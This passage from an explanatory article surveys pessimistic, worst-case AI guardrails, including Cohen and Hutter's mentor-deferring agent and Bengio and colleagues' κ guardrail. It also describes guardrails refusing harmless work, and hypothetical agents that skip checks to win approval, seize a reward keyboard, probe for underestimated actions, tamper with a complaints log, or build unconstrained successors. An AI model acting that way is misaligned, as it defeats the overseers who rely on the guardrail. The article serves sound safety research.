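When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", because this helps in Copy and does no harm in Reverse Heads. When it lands heads, a maxmin agent planning ahead should also say "tails". Always saying "tails" earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads, so it guarantees at least 0.5 on average. Naming the side that came up earns 1 in Copy but only 0.25 on average in Reverse Heads.

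Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent looks only at what can still happen, "heads" and "tails" each earn 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to prefer either. An infra-Bayesian agent adds what its plan would have contributed if the coin had landed tails:

| Environment | Contribution from tails | Total for saying "heads" | Total for saying "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
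| Copy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reverse Heads | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Worst case | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. The same method works for the urn. An agent with a bet on yellow adds 2/3 − q to each option's score, which restores the original comparison between 2/3 and 1/3, so it names black. Without the bet on yellow, it adds nothing and names red.

Kosoy and Appel are mainly concerned about misspecification. An agent can't have a complete and correct model of the world, because the world contains the agent itself and things more complex than the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a more recent introduction, gives the same motivation. In this framework, a hypothesis is a set of environments that share some property, such as a pattern in every second observation, but can otherwise differ. As long as the real environment has the property, the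 agent's worst-case value is a lower bound on its expected utility, even though the agent has no exact model of that environment.

### Looking before judging harm

Suppose the agent in the folder example, with the same payoffs and threshold of 0.05, can check whether anyone opened the folder in the past month. Half of all folders were opened in that time. The agent has two models. In one, people open the folders they are still using. In the other, they open old folders to copy out what they need, so the unopened folders are the dangerous ones.

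| Model | Harm probability if opened | Harm probability if not opened | Harm probability before checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in use | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Copied out | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Before the check, the probability of harm is 0.04 under both models, and the guardrail allows the deletion. After the check, the worst-case estimate is 0.07 whatever the agent finds, and the guardrail blocks the deletion. This is another example of dilation. An agent that wants approval would do best to skip the check, and someone who wanted to stop the deletion could do so just by supplying the date.

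Nehring's incomplete ranking doesn't help a guardrail that refuses whenever its models disagree, because they do disagree after the check. Infra-Bayesian updating does lead to deletion, since deleting both kinds of folder is worth 0.2 under either model and the agent sticks to that plan. But if the folder was opened and the first model is true, the agent accepts a 7% chance of harm on this folder because unopened folders are safe under that model. That is reasonable as a policy for thousands of folders, but harder to defend to the owner of this one, particularly if the harm is irreversible.

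When refusing is worth 0 under every model, the inconsistency can lead only to unnecessary refusals. Suppose the guardrail updates every model on what it finds and approves an action only when its expected value is positive under all of them. Each finding then leads either to a refusal worth 0 or to an approval with positive expected value under every model, so looking first can't have a lower expected value than always refusing under any model. This no longer holds when refusing can also do harm, as on the nearly full server.

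A worst-case agent sometimes values evidence more than an agent that averages over the models. The date is a problem because the models disagree about what it means. If the agent instead asks the team whether anybody needs the files, and the answer is reliable under all three of the original models, it can delete the folder only when doing so is harmless. That policy is worth at least 0.8 even under the high-harm model. Without asking, the agent would refuse to delete the folder and get 0, so the answer is worth 0.8 to it. An averaging agent would delete the folder without asking, for an expected value of 0.736. Asking raises that to about 0.987, so the answer is worth only about 0.25 to it.

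## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

In the last example, a worst-case agent did well by asking the team before it deleted anything. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed a more general agent that takes the worst case over its models and can hand control to a mentor, such as a human operator. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), they explain that in a complex environment it is infeasible for designers to define every bad outcome in order to forbid it, so they wanted an agent that would also avoid the ones nobody had thought of.

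### From β to a plausible set

The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It has a list of world-models, possibly infinite, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It updates their weights by Bayes' rule, ranks them by posterior weight, and adds them to its plausible set from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the best worst case:

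$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is the plausible set at step t, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted future reward that policy π can expect under model ν. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix takes a new minimum at every step, which brings back the rectangular sets of the previous section.)

In the folder example, the three models have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. With β = 0.90, the first two are enough because their weights add up to 0.95, so the agent drops the high-harm model and deletes the folder. With β = 0.95, the total has to exceed 0.95, so the agent keeps all three models and refuses.

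After ten harmless deletions, the high-harm model has so little weight left that the agent with β = 0.95 drops it and deletes the folder. But an agent that refuses to delete anything won't produce that evidence itself.

### When the agent asks for help

The same problem comes up whenever the agent could learn by trying a new action. Suppose a familiar action earns 0.6 per step under every plausible model, while an untried one earns 0.9 under one model and 0.2 under another. A single trial would show which model is right, so an agent that gave the two models equal weight and had many steps left would try the new action. But if the second model is true, any plan that includes the trial earns less than repeating the familiar action. The pessimistic agent therefore never tries the new action and never finds out whether it is better.

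Cohen and Hutter's solution is to let a mentor do the exploring. The agent keeps a second set of models, which predict what the mentor would do, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the value X of following that mentor-model in that world.
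2. It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z.

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers with 15% probability. If X and Y differ by only 0.05, the probability is 2.5%. The agent also defers whenever Y is 0, which means every available policy is worthless under some plausible model.

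This comparison favors the mentor, because the agent estimates its own performance with the most pessimistic model in its plausible set and the mentor's with a model drawn from the whole posterior. The agent therefore tends to defer often while its models' predictions differ, and less as they converge.

### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's in value, and the probability of deferring goes to 0. These results require the true world-model and the mentor's true policy to be among the models the agent considers. Actual rewards must also stay above some small positive number, so that the agent doesn't keep deferring because Y is 0.

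These results don't limit how long the agent may take to do as well as the mentor. They also compare the agent with the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. So an agent that wrecks a server early on can still satisfy the first result, as long as it eventually does as well as the mentor would with a wrecked server. Protection against that kind of damage has to come from a separate safety result.

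The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. In the long run the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is.

### Respect for precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove a safety result for any event E that a program could recognize from the agent's history within a set limit on time and memory. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it.

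The proof uses a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The agent's list contains every world-model that a program can run within the limit, so it contains the twin. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two models, so the twin's weight stays at a fixed fraction c<sub>E</sub> of the true model's weight.

As long as the twin is in the plausible set, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it defers to the mentor. The twin is certain to be in the set if its weight is above 1 − β, because the models left out have less than that between them. The true model's weight probably won't fall far below its starting value w (the next section explains why), so the probability that the agent respects the precedent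 is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w}.$$

The designers don't have to tell the agent what E is. They need to know only roughly how hard the bad outcome is to recognize, because the list contains a twin for every event that a program can recognize within the limit. Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead".

The result covers only events that happen as soon as the agent acts. Taking an action that will probably cause E next year is also an event, but it may be much harder to recognize than E itself and may fall outside the limit.

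### How high β has to be

Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and its twin with a thousandth of that weight. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, 1 − β must be at most one in ten million. With β = 0.95, which was enough to stop the agent from deleting the folder, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first N actions, so that the true model has a large weight by the time the agent takes over. That helps with w, but not with c<sub>E</sub>, because the twin gains weight at the same rate. A common prior in theoretical work of this kind halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program. If it takes 100 extra bits to describe E, c<sub>E</sub> is about 10<sup>−30</sup>, and 1 − β would have to be below about 10<sup>−32</sup>.

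A lower β may be enough to prevent some disasters. Suppose an agent has two models of where its rewards come from. In one, they depend on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on which keys somebody presses on a particular keyboard. If the agent believes the second model, it has a reason to seize the keyboard. But if the first model is also in the plausible set, seizing the keyboard has a poor worst case because it would upset the operators. michaelcohen thinks preventing the seizure requires a much lower β than the formal guarantee does. The argument is informal, but it depends on two fairly natural models instead of an improbable twin.

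### What the guarantee leaves out

The performance results and the safety result both assume that the true model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption quite safe by including every world-model that a computer could simulate, but then nobody can compute the posterior in practice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that a finite list of environments would solve both problems but is unrealistic in many settings.

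A practical version would need an approximation, which might not keep the guarantee. Cohen has suggested using an adversary to search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. His doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), also develops a faster statistical method for estimating uncertainty, because pessimistic agents need such estimates.

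Another problem is that the proof doesn't depend on E being bad. Useful events have twins too, so an agent that respects precedent won't be the first to cause a catastrophe, but it also won't be the first to cure a disease. Commenting on the forum post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that a method that ignores what people value could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful. Cohen had already conceded that an agent with a safe β might never become much better than a human.

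Cohen and Hutter offer an informal reply. They think people very often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. That seems plausible, but their argument assumes β = 0.99, and the safety guarantee may require a β far closer to 1.

The guarantee also depends on what the mentor does. If the mentor once deletes a folder that somebody needs and rewards continue afterward, the evidence refutes the twin, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same.

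Even a mentor who is safe when acting alone may not be safe when taking over from the agent. In the coin example, suppose an observer is watching for signs that the coin favors heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% sure that the coin was unfair. With the pessimistic agent, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. But if the theorem covers this event and β is high enough, the agent probably won't make the choice that convinces the observer. In that case, the mentor usually makes it, with an ordinary coin flip after the agent has chosen heads many times.

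### What later work kept

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) kept the worst case but applied it to models of the mentor. Its agent imitates the mentor instead of seeking rewards. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor gives that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives deleting a folder a probability of 0.7 and keeping it 0.3, while another gives deleting 0.2 and keeping 0.8. The agent deletes the folder with probability 0.2, keeps it with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.5.

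In a toy simulation, an imitator of this kind recommended restaurants to the demanding clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million models of the human agent it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, most of which involved no client, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda still had to assume that the true model of the human agent was among those the imitator started with, and they could give no general guidance on where to set the cutoff for plausible models.

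In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) used this imitator to restrain an agent that does seek rewards. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning while penalizing them for straying too far from a base model that imitates people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues prove that this penalty can be weak in new situations if the base model averages over its hypotheses, because such a model can't rule out simple behavior that people would never show.

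Cohen and colleagues found a mild version of the problem in an experiment. A language model playing a teacher earned rewards when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Despite the penalty, it learned to stay silent much of the time, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. A pessimistic imitator would be a stricter base model, since it never makes an action more likely than the real mentor does, provided its plausible set includes the true model of the mentor. Nobody has a practical way to build one. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

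Plaut and colleagues kept the mentor but dropped the Bayesian models. Their agent assumes that what the mentor did in one situation is probably also safe in a similar one. They prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, the agent's rate of asking and its risk beyond the mentor's both go to 0 over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also uses the mentor as the standard for avoiding catastrophe.

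Cohen himself made the biggest change in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which goes back to averaging over models instead of taking the worst case. Actual rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value of the agent's best policy falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, a 0.2% probability of getting −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over. In the folder example, this would mean raising the severity of the harm instead of using the most pessimistic estimate.

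They consider the new agent simpler than the 2020 one and prove more about it. It can learn from several mentors. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best of them grows only slightly faster than T<sup>2/3</sup>, where T is the total number of steps. It also respects precedent if L is large enough, though the required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event.

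Aryal and colleagues still use the worst case in their infra-Bayesian agents, partly because they think the average may be the wrong target when the environment responds to the agent's policy.

Averaging doesn't solve the older agent's other problems. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute the new agent exactly, that it avoids both good and bad novelty, and that its mentors have to be safe. They add that the agent might build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor who took over afterward might be unable to stop it.

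## A guardrail that trusts the most cautious plausible theory

Cohen and Hutter's agent applies worst-case reasoning to everything it does. Cohen later worked with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others on a more limited design, in which one system proposes actions and a guardrail only decides which to block. They presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

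Bengio and colleagues start from the committee in the first section. Taking its highest harm estimate makes sense if all the members' theories fit the data equally well. But if anyone can join, somebody will predict disaster from every action, and the guardrail will block everything. They therefore use each theory's posterior weight to decide how seriously to take it. They prove two bounds on the true probability of harm, one for independent data and one that also covers data an agent collects as it acts.

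### The bound for independent data

The first bound assumes the observations are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), like repeated draws from the same urn. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by its harm probability, finds the model with the highest product, and uses that model's harm probability as the estimate.

In the folder example, the products are 0.0007 for the low-harm model, 0.0025 for the middle one and 0.01 for the high-harm one. The high-harm model has the highest product, so the estimate is 0.2 and the guardrail blocks the deletion. After seven harmless deletions, the middle model has the highest product and the estimate falls to 0.01.

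With enough i.i.d. data, the true model ends up with more weight than any other. If another model then has a higher product of weight and harm probability, its harm probability must be higher, because its weight is lower. So the estimate can't be below the true probability of harm.

Nobody can tell when there is enough data. If the high-harm model is true, there is a 21% chance that the first seven deletions are all harmless, and the guardrail would then approve the next one based on a harm estimate of 0.01.

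Identifying the true model takes less data when the models' predictions differ more. If the high-harm model is true, its odds relative to the middle model typically grow tenfold every five or six deletions. If the low-harm model is true, the same gain takes about 340 deletions, because the low-harm and middle models both predict that nearly all deletions are harmless.

An agent's data usually aren't independent, because what it observes depends on what it did earlier. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data unrealistic, and they prefer to make fewer assumptions when safety is at stake.

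### The general bound

The second bound takes the worst case over a plausible set. The guardrail ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if

$$\text{its weight} \;\ge\; \kappa \times \text{(combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it)}.$$

The plausibility cutoff κ is a number between 0 and 1. (Cohen and Hutter's agent instead adds models until their combined weight exceeds β.) Here is the rule applied to the folder:

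| Model | Weight | Running total | Weight ÷ running total | κ = 0.10 | κ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-harm | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | Keep | Keep |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | Keep | Keep |
| High-harm | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | Drop | Keep |

With κ = 0.10, the worst-case harm estimate is 0.01, below the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail allows the deletion. With κ = 0.05, the estimate is 0.2, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

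We want to choose κ so that the true model always stays in the set. To do that, we need to know how far the true model's weight can fall when the data are misleading.

Let w be the true model's current weight and p\*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let m(z) be the average of all the models' probabilities for z, weighted by their posterior weights. By Bayes' rule, the true model's new weight is w p\*(z)/m(z). The inverse of the new weight, averaged over what might happen next, is

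$$\sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{m(z)}{w\,p^*(z)} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_z m(z) \le \frac{1}{w}.$$

The factor p\*(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. The inverse weight therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

For example, suppose the high-harm model is true. Its weight is 0.05, so the inverse is 20. The next deletion has a 0.2 probability of doing harm, in which case the inverse drops to about 1.3, and a 0.8 probability of doing no harm, in which case it rises to about 24.7. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 20.

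Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the inverse ever grows large. If a positive quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare such a quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times what you paid, you could expect to profit by buying the stock and waiting for that price.

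Applied to the inverse weight, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If

$$\kappa < \delta \times \text{prior weight of the true model},$$

then, with the same probability, the true model's weight always stays above κ. The running total can't exceed 1, so the true model always passes the cutoff. The highest harm estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true probability of harm, at every step and for every action.

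This limit on how far the weight can fall can't be made much tighter in general. Suppose an audit comes out clean 5% of the time under the true model and always under its only rival. If the true model starts with a small weight, a clean audit cuts that weight to about a twentieth of its starting value. If the two models agree about everything else, no later evidence can restore it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't need a plausible set. It is the highest product of a model's posterior weight and its harm probability, divided by δ times the true model's prior weight. In the folder example, with equal priors and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.6. With a prior of 0.001 on the true model, it gives 200, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The bound from the plausible set cannot exceed 1, but the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

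### Why a small prior requires a small κ

In the folder example, each model started with a weight of one third. A κ of 0.05 therefore gives a guarantee of only about 85%, and a κ of 0.10 gives about 70%. For a 99% guarantee, κ has to be below 0.0033.

With more models to choose from, the true one usually starts with a much smaller weight:

| Prior weight of the true model | κ must be below, for a 99% guarantee |
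|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0033 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00000001 |
| 2<sup>−100</sup> (halved for each bit of a 100-bit program) | About 10<sup>−32</sup> |

A small κ keeps many false models in the set. Suppose there are a million models with equal priors and κ is one in 100 million. A model then stays in the set until its weight falls to about a hundredth of its starting value. At the start, the set contains all million models, so the guardrail blocks any action that is too dangerous according to even one of them.

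Simple false models can be harder to remove, because they often start with more weight than the true one. Suppose a crude model gives every deletion a 0.06 chance of harm and starts with a weight of 0.01, and the remaining weight is on models that put the chance at 0.01. With the same κ, it takes about 270 harmless deletions in a row to remove the crude model. Until then, the guardrail blocks the agent's own deletions, so the evidence has to come from someone else's deletions.

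### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated bandit problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculations. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing their average payoffs.

Each of the 10 arms has a random selection from 10 possible features. The agent can see an arm's features but doesn't know which are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, but individual rewards vary randomly. The agent starts with 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 equally likely models, one for each possible set of valuable features, and updates their weights after each reward. It tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

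If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm, so pulling an arm that good sets off an explosion about half the time. They designed the problem to imitate situations in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

An episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of an explosion is above a threshold, and the episode ends if no arms are left. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail:

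- The i.i.d. guardrail uses the first bound, although its assumptions don't hold here.
- The κ guardrail uses the highest estimate in the plausible set.
- The averaging guardrail uses the posterior average.
- The "cheating" guardrail uses the true probability of an explosion, which a real system wouldn't know.

With κ close to 0, the κ guardrail rejected almost everything. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent also earned little, even when the threshold was fairly high. The i.i.d. guardrail was similarly cautious.

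With κ close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1, explosions eventually ended so many episodes early that rewards began to fall.

Middling values of κ gave results similar to averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The folder example shows how a worst-case rule can be less cautious than averaging. With κ = 0.10, the worst-case estimate is 0.01, lower than the posterior average of 0.0132, because the average still includes the high-harm model that the cutoff drops. At κ = 1, only the most probable model is left, and the estimate is 0.001.

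Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, since small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be about 93%.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, and Bengio and colleagues compared the κ guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities of harm. Each model has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless κ is below about 0.001. At larger values, the estimates were still at least as high as the true probabilities far more often than the theorem required, but mainly because the guardrail overestimated the harm of the safer actions. A guardrail with a high κ usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5, which is a serious weakness because those are the actions it most needs to block.

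The experiment suggests that a κ small enough for the formal guarantee may make the agent nearly useless, even in a problem with only 1,024 models. The experiment is also an easy test in some respects, because the true model is always on the list, the calculations are exact, and the agent isn't trying to get around the guardrail.

### When no model is true

The guarantee holds only if the true model has a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise, adapted here to deletions. Suppose half of all deletions of some kind are harmful, but the guardrail has only two models, which assign harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Each harmless deletion multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by 9, and each harmful one divides them by 9.

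The odds never converge, however much data the guardrail collects. Infinitely often, the harmless deletions will outnumber the harmful ones by at least two. The weight of the 0.9 model is then about 0.012 or less, so a guardrail with κ = 0.05 drops it and puts the probability of harm at 0.1.

With i.i.d. data, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth, even if none of them is true. "Closest" here means best at predicting the data as a whole, so the model that best predicts a server's ordinary traffic may still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

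A broader prior is more likely to include the true model, but it usually gives that model a smaller prior probability, so κ has to be smaller too. Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without modeling the whole world. They leave this as an open problem.

### When the calculations are approximate

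The exact posterior is too hard to compute for realistic sets of models, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate it. Bengio is optimistic because such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data. The bounds could then improve as AI systems become more powerful.

But small errors can matter a lot near the cutoff. With κ = 0.05, the high-harm model only just qualifies. If the network estimates that model's weight as 0.049 instead of 0.05, the guardrail drops the model and the worst-case estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The same error would barely change the posterior average.

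Lowering κ can provide a margin for errors in the estimated weights. If every estimated weight is at least half the true one, halving κ is enough to keep the true model in the set. However, no such limit is known for the errors of a large neural network.

The guardrail also has to find the most cautious model in the set while the agent waits for an answer. If its search misses that model, the harm estimate may be too low.

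### When the agent looks for loopholes

An agent that searches for the action with the lowest estimated harm tends to find one whose harm is underestimated, as in the first section. An exact version of the κ guardrail avoids this problem if the true model is in the set, because it then doesn't underestimate the harm of any action, however many the agent searches through.

An approximate guardrail loses this protection because its errors differ from action to action. An agent that earns rewards for approved actions can learn which kinds of action get harm estimates that are too low. Bengio and colleagues have no solution to this yet.

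An agent might also tamper with the evidence. Suppose the guardrail learns about harm from a complaints log. One model predicts when deletions do harm, and another predicts when the log *records* harm. As long as the log works properly, the two models make the same predictions, so their relative weights don't change.

If the agent disables the log and then deletes files that people need, the log shows no complaints. The lack of complaints fits the second model better, so the first loses weight even though it is right about the harm. No amount of accurate data collected beforehand would have helped, because the two models made the same predictions about all of it.

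With a small enough κ, both models will probably stay in the set as long as the log has never failed. If the first model also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. But suppose the second model is simpler and started with ten times the weight. If these are the only two models left, the first has a weight of about 0.09, and a guardrail with κ = 0.10 drops it even though there is no evidence against it.

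### Too much caution

The guarantee limits only how often the guardrail underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues list preventing massive overestimates as their first open problem, because some simple models may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, a model that predicts disaster from an action nobody has tried can fit all the data so far.

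They tentatively suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. The demonstrations would count against models that predict harm from the demonstrated actions, but not against a model that predicts, for example, that deleting a folder is harmless when a person does it and harmful when the agent does. Ebtekar and Cohen proved a performance guarantee for their agent with mentors, but it doesn't carry over to this guardrail because their agent averages over models.

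### LawZero's 2026 guardrail

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without goals of its own.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that relies on a Predictor that approximates the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language, rather than taking a maximum over models. The training data separate facts from claims, so "someone said x" is different from "x is true". The training process never rewards the Predictor for what happens after the system releases an answer, so that it has no incentive to steer events.

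Designers choose a harmful event H, and the guardrail compares the Predictor's probability Q of that event in two cases:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold. The same comparison works for an action, except that the system takes some cautious default instead of withholding an answer. A high-harm model raises Q only in proportion to its weight.

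Suppose the threshold is 1, which allows the odds of harm to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7. Here are three cases based on the folder example:

| Case | Harm probability if the agent refuses | Harm probability if it acts | Δ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original folder, with a small background risk | 0.001 | 0.0132 | 2.6 | Block |
| Nearly full server | 0.3 | 0.0132 | −3.5 | Allow |
| Nearly full server, riskier action | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Allow |

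The second row corrects the mistake of treating refusal as harmless. The third is more troubling because the guardrail allows an action that adds 0.2 to the probability of harm but blocks one that adds only about 0.012. This happens because log-odds measure proportional changes in the odds. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative option, and say that the threshold needs separate analysis in settings where withholding carries risks.

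They still recommend setting the threshold with a margin for approximation error and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. The margin corrects for estimation error, one of the two reasons for pessimism given in the first section. They leave to future work an estimator of the error that could be used to adjust the threshold.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the log-odds of H by more than an agreed amount if used behind the guardrail. That probability is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

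Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that has 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users. If each dangerous error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One mistaken belief about what is harmful to vulnerable people could cause errors in thousands of conversations at once, so R could be far larger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

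The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by the true model. If the high-harm model of the folder is true, a perfectly honest Predictor still gives the posterior average of 0.0132, which is far too low. The theorem does not cover harm from such honest mistakes, but the 2024 guardrail is meant to prevent them by taking a maximum.

Other out-of-scope problems include misuse, hostile queries, the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The theorem also doesn't tell designers how to choose H. A limit on each release doesn't by itself limit the total. If 20 releases each raised the log-odds by 0.2 and the increases added up, a harm probability of 0.001 would become about 0.05. Bengio and colleagues say designers have to check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

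LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero's research page lists a non-technical overview of the system and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations, but no test of the guardrail. The page is incomplete, since it omits the July paper, but Be Giant still described the system as under construction in November.

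## Choosing from a fixed dataset: what theory says for pessimism

The guardrails above start with a list of models and a weight for each. Many learning systems instead have only a record of past actions and their results, and can't run further trials before they choose. Learning from such a record is called offline reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the system has k options, some past trials of each, and one choice to make.

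Suppose the agent that manages the servers has to choose a backup tool. Its log contains 100 trials of tool A, with an average score of 0.60, and 4 trials of tool B, with an average of 0.70. Each tool's true mean score is between 0 and 1, but individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.

### Three ways to read the log

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare three rules for this problem. Two of them use a range around each option's average, which extends in both directions by

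$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where n is the number of trials. With this width, the probability that any option's true mean is below its range is at most δ. For k = 2 and δ = 0.1, the ranges are:

| Tool | Trials | Average | Width b | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 1.22 | −0.52 | 1.92 |

The greedy rule picks B because it has the highest average. The upper confidence bound rule also picks B because it has the highest upper limit. The pessimistic lower confidence bound rule picks A because it has the highest lower limit. It would pick B instead if B's average of 0.70 came from at least 51 trials.

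The pessimistic rule is maxmin again. Its plausible set contains every combination of true means within the ranges, and an option's lower limit is its worst case over that set. Here the set comes from data, but someone still has to choose δ.

Optimism makes more sense when an agent can keep experimenting, because if it overestimates an option, it tries that option and discovers the error. With a fixed dataset, the agent may never correct the mistake.

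### The optimizer's curse

As the first section showed, an agent that picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 options, the average gap is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2011) in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

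Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. If the three true values are 1 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (That figure comes from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; their original paper gave 0.22.)

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, lowering each by the same amount doesn't change which option ranks highest. It can still change whether that option passes a guardrail with a fixed threshold.

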